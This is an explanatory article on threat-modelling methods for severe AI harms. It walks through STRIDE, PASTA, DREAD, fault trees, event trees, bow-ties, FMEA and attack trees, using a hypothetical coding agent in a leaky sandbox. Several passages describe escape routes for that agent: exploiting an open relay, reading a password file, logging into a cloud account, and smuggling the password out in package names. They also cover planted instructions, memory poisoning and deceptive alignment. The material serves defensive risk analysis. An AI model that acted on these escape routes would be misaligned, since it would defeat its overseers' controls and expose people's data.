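# Threat-modelling methods for severe AI harms and the treatment of operating-environment constraints

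## What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Software engineers developed threat modelling to find weak points in computer systems before attackers did. AI developers, regulators and researchers now use it to reason about severe harms from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or AI systems that people can no longer stop. A threat model is usually a document or diagram that readers use to decide what to test, what to guard and whether to release a system.

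Suppose a company runs an AI coding agent, a language model with tools that let it write and execute software without a person approving every command. The company tests the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off group of computers meant to have no internet connection. Because the agent needs ordinary software packages, an engineer has set up a relay server that fetches them from the public internet and passes them into the sandbox. By mistake, the relay also forwards other traffic. One of the test machines holds a file with a working password for the company's cloud account.

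The *hazard*, the source of possible harm, is an agent that can execute code and is close to a route out. The *harm* is the damage that finally results, such as the theft of customer records. A *scenario* is one ordered chain of events from hazard to harm: the agent discovers that the relay forwards its traffic, finds the password, logs in to the cloud account, and so on. The *threat actor* is the person, group or AI system whose actions drive the chain.

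*Capability* is what an AI system can do under favourable conditions, such as find and exploit the fault in the relay. *Propensity* is how readily the system does something it is able to do. An agent might be able to get out and still, in a thousand runs, report the blocked connection and stop. *Affordances* are resources or channels through which the agent can affect the world, such as the relay and the password. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. The agent is authorised to fetch packages through the relay, but not to send data out or to use the password at all.

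Some of these terms have semi-official standing in Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the safety part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sorts the sources of large-scale risk into model capabilities (offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning), model propensities (lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes in its goals) and a mixed group of affordances and other sources. This last group includes access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight, poor infrastructure security and the vulnerability of the setting the model might affect. Permission is not listed separately, but it should be, because an administrator can withdraw permission in a policy document without disabling the password that gives access.

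The *operating environment* consists of the sandbox, the relay, the cloud account and the staff who watch them. An *environment constraint* is a feature of that environment that blocks, slows or limits a step, such as the missing internet connection. A modeller can treat "no internet access" as a fixed assumption or as a variable, something that usually holds but may fail. In the coding agent example, the fixed assumption rules out the theft, so nobody has a reason to inspect the relay.

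### From scenario to risk

A scenario becomes a statement about risk only when it has a likelihood and a consequence. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this from a definition that the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981. Risk, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. In symbols it is a set of triplets,

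R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …},

where each s is a scenario, p its likelihood and x its consequence.

Combining the triplets into a single figure loses information. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing a $1 million clean-up, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives $100,000 a year for both. But a company can pay for the clean-up out of its budget, while the $10 billion event could end the company and hurt many people outside it.

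Most of the numbers that AI developers publish in this area are capability scores, for instance the share of hacking exercises that a model solves. Touzet and colleagues regard such scores as inputs to a risk model and object to their use as its output. A score is in units of exercises solved, and a decision about release needs likelihoods and harms. The coding agent shows what lies between the two. For the customer records to leave the building, a route out has to exist, the agent has to try it, the attempt has to succeed, and the staff have to miss it for long enough. The likelihood of the theft is the product of those four terms, each conditional on the ones before it:

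P(theft) = P(route exists) × P(agent tries) × P(attempt succeeds) × P(staff miss it).

A hacking score bears mainly on the success term. If a better model doubles that term, it doubles the product. If the engineer repairs the relay and no other way out exists, the product falls to zero whatever the score. The separation is not perfectly clean, since a stronger agent finds routes that a weaker one overlooks and may also be harder to notice, so a rising score can push up several terms together. (How to put defensible numbers on such terms is the business of numerical estimation.)

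Scores are most useful when they are low. If a model fails every relevant exercise, even after skilled testers have done their best to draw out its abilities, the success term is close to zero and the rest of the chain hardly matters. After a high score, the rest of the chain still has to be assessed. What a low score shows also depends on the scenario, because the testers have to try as hard as the people in it would. The Code explicitly requires evaluators to at least match the scenario's misuse actors at getting performance out of a model.

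### Threat model or risk model

Writers on AI risk disagree about what to call this work. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, use *risk modelling* for the whole process of building scenarios and estimating how likely and how damaging they are. They use *threat modelling* for the part that usually involves an adversary who specifically intends harm, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, starts from a similar definition in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), centred on how threat actors might use frontier AI. But the report also has analysts consider how a model's capabilities might "inadvertently lead to harm", which can happen without an adversary.

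Other usage is wider. Risk assessment guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts accidental, structural and environmental threat sources alongside adversarial ones, so the analysis can include a failed disk or a flood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses "threat modeling" for a method that looks for hazards in an AI system's incompetence as well as its competence.

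The EU Code's glossary notes that people often use "risk modelling" and "threat modelling" interchangeably. The Code uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Its term covers only the pathways by which a risk might come about. Estimating probability and severity falls under a separate measure, so the Code's "risk modelling" covers roughly half of what Touzet and colleagues mean by the term.

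From here on, *threat model* has the broader sense and covers both hostile and non-hostile drivers. The narrow sense is useful because it draws attention to how adversaries adapt. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the window, whereas a worn valve does not respond to safeguards, and a model of hostile action that ignores this will overrate every safeguard in it. But the narrow sense handles the coding agent badly. An agent that gets round a block to finish a task need not intend harm to anyone, and an analyst who had to settle its intentions first would be unable to start the model. A *risk model* is a set of scenarios with estimates of their likelihood and severity, so adding those estimates to a threat model makes it a risk model.

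### Who or what drives the scenario

The same sandbox can host misuse, loss of control or an accident, depending on who or what moves events along.

In *misuse*, a person or group deliberately uses the AI system to cause harm. For example, a dishonest employee orders a company's AI agent to copy customer records, or an outsider plants instructions in a software package that the agent will read. In *loss of control*, the AI system's own actions cause the harm, and people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. For example, the agent uses a company password to start copies of itself on cloud machines that the company does not know about. In an *accident*, a fault or mistake leads to a harmful step that neither a person nor the AI system intended, such as a test script with a wrong address overwriting a live database.

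Accidents and loss of control are not clearly separated, partly because definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the situation must be and whether it must be permanent. The Code defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no minimum for damage or duration. An agent that runs uncontrolled for an hour before an engineer cuts the power might qualify under that definition, but not under one limited to situations beyond recovery.

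In real chains, the driver also changes partway through. The engineer's mistake with the relay opens the route, the agent takes it, and a criminal who finds the exposed data carries out the remaining steps. It is better to record the driver at each step than to classify the whole scenario under one driver, because different drivers need different safeguards. Background checks can screen out employees who would misuse a valid login, for example, but they don't fix a misconfigured relay.

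### Why severe harms are hard to model

The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates in nuclear engineering often rest on historical failure rates of components, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that do exist often come from expert consultation. Modellers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Records of smaller incidents and near misses help with the early steps in a chain of events leading to harm, but they don't show how often a small incident would become a very large one.

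The open-endedness of AI systems is another difficulty. Jackson and colleagues trace classical risk assessment back to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, whose analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. This procedure works if analysts can list the ways of failing in advance. But a general-purpose AI model does thousands of different jobs in settings its developer never sees, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no complete blueprint of a model, because its internal workings come from training, not from engineers designing each part. They also doubt that laboratory observation can establish with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere. This seems a worse problem than missing data, because analysts can show the uncertainty from poor data as a wide range around p, but they cannot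 estimate p for a scenario that nobody thought of.

Rapid change makes both difficulties worse. A model may gain abilities between its assessment and its release, or afterwards when someone connects it to new tools. Jackson and colleagues point out that the established cybersecurity frameworks are based on the assumption that attackers are human and have fairly stable characteristics. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, and it requires companies to re-examine their safety frameworks at least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market. It is debatable whether 12 months is short enough, although serious incidents and material changes in a model's risks trigger an earlier review.

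### What the law requires

Measure 3.3 of the Code, the European provision on risk modelling, commits signatories to model each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. They must build on the scenarios they developed under Measure 2.2 and take account of model evaluations, incident data and other sources. Under Measure 3.4, they must then estimate probability and severity, in words, bands or figures. Every signatory has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The glossary describes the state of the art broadly, as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and names no method. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods would qualify.

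The Code is voluntary and dates from 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission.

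California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. People often shorten its threshold to fifty deaths or a billion dollars, but the enacted text also counts serious injuries. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train) will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

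- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute addresses all three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. It defines the consequence with numbers and the scenario by type, but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". The consequence threshold is low by some standards. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The scenario types are narrow. On its face, the definition leaves out a cyberattack that a person directs closely with a model's help, and a billion dollars of fraud spread over thousands of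 separate incidents. It also excludes risks from information already public in substantially similar form.

SB 53 prescribes no modelling method. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the company with the coding agent were a developer of that size testing its own frontier model, it would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from the sandbox in those summaries.

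Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 (La Nación, Argentina, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In September 2026 he signed two laws on independent audits of AI systems (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 November 2026 the state recommended more legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight duties for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

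## Finding threats with checklists and taxonomies

Threat modelling begins with a search for scenarios, since the model will omit any that nobody thinks of. Security engineers usually go through a diagram of the system part by part, checking each part against a list of ways computer systems fail. The best-known checklist, STRIDE, originated in a 1999 internal Microsoft document by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder. Newer checklists cover AI agents, and one recent method instead involves searching through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, resources and possible effects.

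### Drawing the system

The drawing is a *data-flow diagram*. Rectangles stand for external entities (people, websites and other systems outside the designers' control), circles for processes (running code), pairs of parallel lines for data stores such as files and databases, and arrows for moving data. Microsoft's engineers added dotted lines for *trust boundaries*, which Shostack (2008) defines in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Examples include the edge of a virtual machine and the line between a private network and the public internet.

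For the coding agent, the external entities are the engineer who sets the tasks and the public package sites. The agent and the relay are processes. The data stores are the test machine's disk, the log of the agent's commands and the customer records in the cloud account. One dotted line surrounds the sandbox and another surrounds the cloud account. The relay straddles the line around the sandbox.

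Some rules of thumb help catch a bad diagram. For example, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues insist in *Threat Modeling* that every data store has a reader and a writer, because data that is written but never read usually means the diagram leaves out whoever reads it. If the analyst cannot name a person or program that reads the command log, the diagram may be wrong, or the company may have nobody watching the agent.

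A subtler mistake is to draw the system from its documentation. The relay exists to fetch packages, so a diagram drawn this way shows only package traffic passing through it. The modeller then treats "no internet access" as fixed, and no checklist applied afterwards will recover the missing route. Hernan and colleagues give a similar case, in which a modeller assumes that a database sits on the same machine as the program feeding it. If the database is elsewhere, a data flow that was treated as internal and protected is in fact exposed. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* tells designers to challenge such assumptions, for example that open-source components contain no malicious code, and to work out what happens if they are false. For the relay, that means reading its configuration, or sending something other than a package request from inside the sandbox to see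 whether it gets through.

### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which breaks a property that a secure system should have. Microsoft used to ask its teams to brainstorm threats from the diagram, and Shostack (2007) reports in *STRIDE chart* that this worked much better with some structure. In the later procedure, "STRIDE per element", the type of symbol determines which threats the analyst checks for. Data flows and data stores are checked for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; external entities for spoofing and repudiation; and processes for all six. Data stores that hold logs are also checked for repudiation, because an intruder may want to delete the evidence.

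A pass over the coding agent might produce these findings:

| Category | Property it breaks | Part of the diagram | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authentication | Engineer (external entity) | The cloud account accepts the password from anyone, so the agent can log in as the engineer. |
| Tampering (changing data or code) | Integrity | Packages entering the sandbox (data flow) | An outsider can plant instructions for the agent in a package. |
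| Repudiation (denying an action) | Non-repudiation | Command log (data store) | The agent and the engineers share one machine account, so the log does not show who ran a command. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Test machine's disk (data store) | The agent can read the file with the password. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Relay (process) | An agent stuck in a loop can swamp the relay with download requests and stop other teams' work. |
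| Elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised powers) | Authorisation | Relay (process) | The relay forwards any traffic, so permission to fetch packages amounts to internet access. |

To steal the customer records, an attacker must use the last finding in the table, then the password file, then the false login. STRIDE doesn't put these steps in order. Hernan and colleagues advise analysts not to get caught up in tracking every follow-up consequence, and they concede that components that each resist a threat may be vulnerable to it when combined.

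An AI agent doesn't fit the diagram's symbols well. Shostack defines a process as "code" and an external entity as something outside the designers' control, and an agent is both. An analyst who draws it as a process will mainly find threats against the agent, such as planted instructions. Drawing it as an external entity behind its own trust boundary makes the agent a source of suspect traffic. Hernan and colleagues redrew a sales force's laptops this way, reasoning that an attacker at that end can do anything and need not use the official software. Drawing the agent both ways is worthwhile, but if there is time for only one drawing, the external entity is the better choice for severe harms, because the theft starts with something the agent sends out.

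Sources differ on how much a checklist can do without an expert's help. Microsoft's current guidance recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Shostack found that the advice to think like an attacker meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it, and he compared it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. The advice is even harder to follow when the threat is an AI agent, which may have no criminal motive for the analyst to imagine.

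### PASTA and DREAD

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, starts from what the system's owner stands to lose. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana created it, and it follows the attacker through its middle stages. *Seven steps of PASTA* (2018), a set of class notes, lists seven stages, which for the coding agent would run roughly as follows:

1. *Objectives.* The company decides that customer records must not leave the cloud account and works out what a leak would cost.
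2. *Technical scope.* The analyst lists the sandbox, the relay, the cloud account and the software on each.
3. *Decomposition.* The analyst draws the data-flow diagram.
4. *Threat analysis.* The team considers who or what might get at the records, and how.
5. *Weaknesses and vulnerabilities.* The team finds the relay's fault and the password file.
6. *Attack modelling and simulation.* Testers try the route from inside the sandbox.
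7. *Risk analysis and management.* The company chooses fixes according to the losses they would prevent.

UcedaVélez's firm, VerSprite, sells PASTA as a service. Its *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* incorporates other tools at set stages, including published vulnerability data in stage 5, attack trees in stage 6 and quantitative risk models in stage 7. PASTA is therefore mostly a schedule for using other methods, and a team that skips them gets little from it. AI changes stage 6 most. A company cannot have the criminals it fears rehearse an attack, but it can run its own AI agent a thousand times in a copy of the sandbox. If the agent never takes the attack route in these runs, that is useful evidence but far from proof that it would not do so under other conditions.

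DREAD ranks threats that have already been found. In *Chapter 3* of a Microsoft guide to web security, Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) score each threat from 1 to 3 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and add up the scores. Totals of 12 to 15 are high risk, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low. The threat of an attacker picking up login details by monitoring the network scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. The five criteria were meant to settle arguments, since team members usually disagreed about a simple rating of probability times damage.

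Adding the scores can rank a severe threat below a trivial one. A threat with the highest score for damage and the lowest for everything else totals 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, a low risk. A trivial leak that affects every user and is easy to find, repeat and exploit totals 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13, a high risk. The damage scale also gives its top score to any attack that takes over the system as administrator, so a wrecked website and a wrecked power grid can score the same.

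Scores also go out of date. Suppose the faulty relay scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11, a medium risk, on the day the engineer installs it. The 1 is for discoverability, because hardly anyone would notice the fault. The exploitability score depends on the skill an attack needs, and ranges from attacks that need an extremely skilled person to those a novice programmer could manage. If the company later installs a stronger agent that finds and uses the fault within minutes, exploitability and discoverability both rise to 3 and the total rises to 14, even though the relay has not changed.

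Shostack complained in 2008 that DREAD added numbers without defining their scales, which could make a judgement look like a calculation. His complaint fits the versions scored from 0 to 10 better than the version by Meier and colleagues, which describes each of its three levels. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, adds that raters without calibration differ over what separates a 6 from a 7, and that a flaw's discoverability can jump overnight when an outsider publishes it. Microsoft switched to a "bug bar", which sets severity by the type of flaw, after DREAD scores repeatedly conflicted with the urgency of flaws that outsiders had reported.

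### Catalogues of known techniques

STRIDE's categories are abstract enough to fit almost any software. The American non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a much more concrete catalogue of techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. It groups these techniques by *tactic*, the intruder's immediate aim, such as collecting credentials or moving data out. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data.

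An analyst can compare the catalogue with the diagram and look for matches. The coding agent's route matches at least two ATT&CK entries, one for taking credentials from files and one for logging in through valid accounts. A match lets the analyst draw on other people's experience of how the technique works and how to detect it. It also gives modellers a standard step whose probability they can estimate. However, most techniques enter the catalogue after somebody has used them, so it helps least with routes that no intruder has tried.

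### Guidance for AI agents

OWASP, an open-source community for software security, has produced the most widely reviewed guidance on agents so far. Its *Agentic AI* (2025; version 1.1, December 2025) argues that STRIDE and PASTA are rooted in traditional software vulnerabilities and need extending. It uses a standard model of an agent, consisting of an application, one or more language models, the tools and services the agent can call, a long-term memory store and other data sources. It identifies memory and tools as two key routes of attack. For instance, an attacker can poison an agent's memory so that false information carries over into later tasks.

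Several of OWASP's threats concern permissions. A *confused deputy* is an agent with more privileges than the person instructing it, which an attacker tricks into doing something the attacker could not do directly, such as running a restricted database query. Agents also tend to work under machine accounts and access keys, which may lack the session-by-session oversight that human logins get. And an agent can combine properly restricted tools in ways that an analyst who checks the tools one at a time will miss. For example, the coding agent might have one tool that reads files and another that requests packages. If it reads the password with the file tool and then writes it into the name of a package it requests, it has sent the password out of the sandbox without breaking either tool's rules.

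OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE to agents, in which analysts look for threats in each layer of the system's architecture. Working by layer helps because a STRIDE diagram may show the whole agent as one circle, which hides the traffic between the model and its memory. OWASP did not adopt MAESTRO for its own guide, partly because a full methodology can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers older machine-learning and application threats. It still recommends that practitioners note MAESTRO's additions for agents when choosing a method.

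In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. It is a quick starting point but is not enough for finding rare and catastrophic threats, because a ranking of the risks that worry most organisations running agents is unlikely to include them.

### Searching by aspect

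All these lists start from attacks or weaknesses. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system, because they think existing assessments concentrate on commonly cited hazards and leave many other possible hazards unexamined. Their criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given context, applies directly to the sandbox. To keep the argument manageable, assessors may define a context narrower than the one the system operates in, and so overlook the risks outside it.

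Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It organises the search by four kinds of "aspects". For the coding agent, the *capabilities* include finding faults in a network, and the *domain knowledge* includes how cloud accounts work. The *affordances* are the relay and the password, which appear later as variables in the operating environment. The *impact domains* are the areas of life that could be harmed, here the privacy of the company's customers.

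The assessor takes the aspects one by one and, according to the summary by Jackson and colleagues, examines how each can act as a bottleneck, how it interacts with others, and what hazards follow from competence and from incompetence. If the agent has every skill it needs for the theft but no way out of the sandbox, the missing way out is the bottleneck, and a badly configured relay would make all those skills dangerous at once. By considering incompetence, the assessor can find other hazards, such as a clumsy agent pasting the password into a public bug report while asking for help, with no attacker involved.

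The assessor then traces pathways forward from the system's aspects to possible harms, and backward from an impact domain to whatever would make the harm possible. The backward search is a useful check on the forward one. For example, someone who starts from stolen customer records and asks what a thief would need will soon identify the password, even if nobody has yet suspected the relay.

The method rates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures. Even these broad bands distinguish events that a single expected cost would treat as equal. The $1 million clean-up and the $10 billion event compared earlier, for example, differ by four orders of magnitude on each scale. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, and assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind them. Readers can then test an assumption such as "the sandbox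 has no internet access".

A systematic search can still miss risks. Wisakanto and colleagues expect many risks to come from combinations of capabilities, and a list of 40 aspects has 780 pairs, even before counting groups of three. Assessors have to choose which combinations to pursue, and they may well favour the hazards they already had in mind. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can give complete safety guarantees, and they recommend leaving a generous buffer for unforeseen risks.

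### How much the lists cover

STRIDE's six categories cover threats to a computer system, so they can miss harm to people outside it. Suppose a customer with a valid account asks a language model for help making a pathogen more dangerous, and the model gives it. The customer is who they claim to be, the data is intact, the service is running and nobody has exceeded their permissions, so the incident fits none of the categories. This isn't a failure by STRIDE's own standards, because Shostack did not claim that the list applied universally, and Microsoft had tuned it to the kinds of flaw for which it issues software updates.

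For loss of control, Jackson and colleagues object that established security frameworks assume human attackers and also lack the causal structure to trace how a particular AI capability opens a particular route to it. Work on agents has only partly moved beyond the assumption of human attackers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Ten treat the agent as benign but fallible, meaning that it may act on planted instructions or on its own errors, and six define no threat model. The survey's classification of adversaries does not include an agent that deliberately works against its restrictions.

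As of September 2026, there appears to be no public equivalent of ATT&CK for loss of control or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Building one in the same way would be hard because ATT&CK draws on a long record of computer intrusions, whereas biological attacks are rare and loss-of-control incidents have a short history. A detailed public list of weapon-making techniques would also help people trying to make those weapons.

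The main argument for checklists is that they make analyses easy to compare and repeat. Hernan and colleagues observe that, without a method, analysts include only the threats they happen to remember. With a checklist, a company that installs a new model in an existing sandbox can keep its diagram, work through the same questions and see which answers have changed. Two companies can also compare their findings without first agreeing on terms. The categories need not be precise for this to work. In 2007 remarks quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*, David LeBlanc, who helped to popularise STRIDE, admitted that it was not a rigorous classification but defended it as a way to focus debate about a specific problem.

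That is a good reason to use the lists, but it does not make them complete. A shared checklist gives its users the same blind spots, so two analysts' tables may agree only because both analysts looked in the same places. This is fairly easy to fix. Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace the list, and a company that works with frontier models could start by adding a row for harm that someone causes through a permitted use.

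## Tracing the steps from cause to harm

A checklist produces separate findings, such as the coding agent's open relay and readable password file, which are dangerous mainly in combination. Engineers have long diagrammed such combinations for missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. The diagrams run either back from a harm to its causes or forward from a first event to its consequences.

### Fault trees

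A *fault tree* starts with one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards. The analyst lists what would directly cause it, does the same for each of those causes, and stops at *basic events* that need no further breakdown. Gates connect each event to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

For the coding agent, the top event is "customer records leave the cloud account". An AND gate sits under it, because four things have to happen: the agent tries to get out (A), a route exists, the agent finds a working password (F), and the safeguards miss the attempt (M). An OR gate sits under the route, because either the relay forwards ordinary traffic (R) or an engineer has left a temporary connection open (C). In one line:

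Theft = A and (R or C) and F and M.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. Multiplying out the bracket gives two minimal cut sets, {A, R, F, M} and {A, C, F, M}. They are useful even before analysts have any numerical estimates. Repairing the relay prevents only one of the combinations, so the theft remains possible, whereas deleting the password file prevents both. In large systems, analysts look first for minimal cut sets with only one member, because that single failure is enough to cause the top event.

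Cut sets cover only the causes that the analyst included in the fault tree. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) points out that a fault tree models only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, not every possible cause. If the agent can guess a weak password, deleting the file does not prevent the theft, but this tree would not show that.

To put numbers on the tree, the analyst estimates each basic event and works upwards. For two inputs X and Y:

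- AND gate: P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)
- OR gate: P(X or Y) = 1 − (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y))

Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that one occurring does not change the probability of the other. Without that assumption, the output probability is P(X) × P(Y given X) for an AND gate and P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y) for an OR gate.

In a worked example in PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page of software documentation, an OR gate combines probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 to give 0.28. Analysts often add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets instead, which here gives 0.30 because it counts twice the cases in which both events occur. The error is small for machine parts that rarely fail, but it can be large for a capable AI agent that succeeds at most of what it tries. For example, two cut sets with a probability of 0.6 each would add up to 1.2, even though a probability can't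 exceed 1.

Once the basic events have been assigned probabilities, the analyst can also calculate how far the probability of the top event would fall if a given basic event could not happen. NASA reports that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly, so most of the safety budget can go to those events.

### Event trees and the open network

An *event tree* runs forward in time. The analyst picks a first event, lists the safeguards in the order in which they would act, and splits the path at each one into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path, each conditional on what has already happened on that path, gives the probability of its outcome. Large studies use an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for the failure of each safeguard. According to NASA, a study of something as complex as the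 Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

Suppose that the relay is open in every run and that the agent always finds the password. (An uncertain network state would add another term to the calculation.) The agent attempts something outside its task in 1% of runs. A filter on its commands blocks half of these attempts, and the staff stop 60% of those that get past the filter. All these figures are invented. In 100,000 runs, the tree gives:

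| Path | Runs |
|---|---|
| No attempt | 99,000 |
| Attempt, and the filter blocks it | 500 |
| Attempt passes the filter, and the staff stop it | 300 |
| Attempt passes both, and the records leave | 200 |

The safeguards together miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of attempts, so harm occurs in 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one theft in 1,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

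A manager who reads "0.2%" may approve the agent but would probably refuse it at 86%, even though both figures describe the same system. A company may start an agent thousands of times in a week, so a report should give the number of runs alongside any rate per run.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A *bow-tie* combines a fault tree and an event tree in one diagram. The analyst writes a critical event in the middle, draws the fault tree of its causes on the left and the event tree of its consequences on the right, and then marks the safeguards on each path. Safeguards on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage.

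For the coding agent, the event in the middle could be "the agent reaches the public internet". A review of the relay's settings belongs on the left, while passwords that expire within the hour and an alarm on unusual logins to the cloud account belong on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch a much larger bow-tie whose central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include limits on the agent's computing resources, and its measures to limit the damage include an internationally coordinated shutdown procedure.

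Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow-ties to AI developers because the method is simple and focuses on controls. A manager can quickly see, for example, that a company has five barriers before an escape and none after it. The number of barriers can mislead, however, because the alarm on the right of the diagram may depend on the same two engineers who review the relay on the left.

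### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works through a system's parts instead of its events. For each part, a team lists the ways it can fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and the measures that would prevent or limit it. For the relay, the failure might be forwarding traffic other than package requests, the cause a default setting left on, the effect an agent gaining internet access, and the measure a weekly test from inside the sandbox. An extended version, FMECA, ranks the failures by criticality. Many teams multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection into a "risk priority number". The relay failure would score high for difficulty of detection because packages would still arrive as normal.

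In an example from the NASA handbook, the extra detail cuts the estimated chance of system failure by a factor of ten. Two amplifiers work side by side, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An analyst who treats any amplifier failure as fatal to the system gets an estimate of 2 in 1,000. But the other amplifier can cover 90% of these failures, and counting only the remaining 10% gives 2 in 10,000.

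That calculation relies on experience of how this type of amplifier fails. Touzet and colleagues apply the same form to the training process meant to align an AI model with its developers' wishes. The failure mode they consider is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share those wishes while pursuing other goals. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The row is a good reason for more research, but the occurrence rating is a judgement not based on any record of failures. FMEA is much better supported when applied to the relay, the filter and the log than to the model that uses them.

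FMEA also examines one fault at a time. Each cut set for the theft has four members, so a team might mark every row "no serious effect on its own" and miss the theft. The handbook also warns that the exercise is futile if it turns into filling out forms.

### Attack trees

The top of an attack tree is an attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes how to build one. The analyst writes down each goal an attacker might have, lists every way of reaching it, breaks those ways into smaller steps, and then gives the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. The AND and OR gates are the same as in a fault tree. The values in the tree can be yes or no (possible, legal, needs special equipment) or amounts such as cost.

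Costs combine differently from probabilities. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, while an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, because the attacker can choose. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay enough to push the bribe up to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes threatening the person, for $60,000. The raise adds $60,000 to the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the attack, so an analyst who looked only at the bribe would overstate the benefit of the raise by half.

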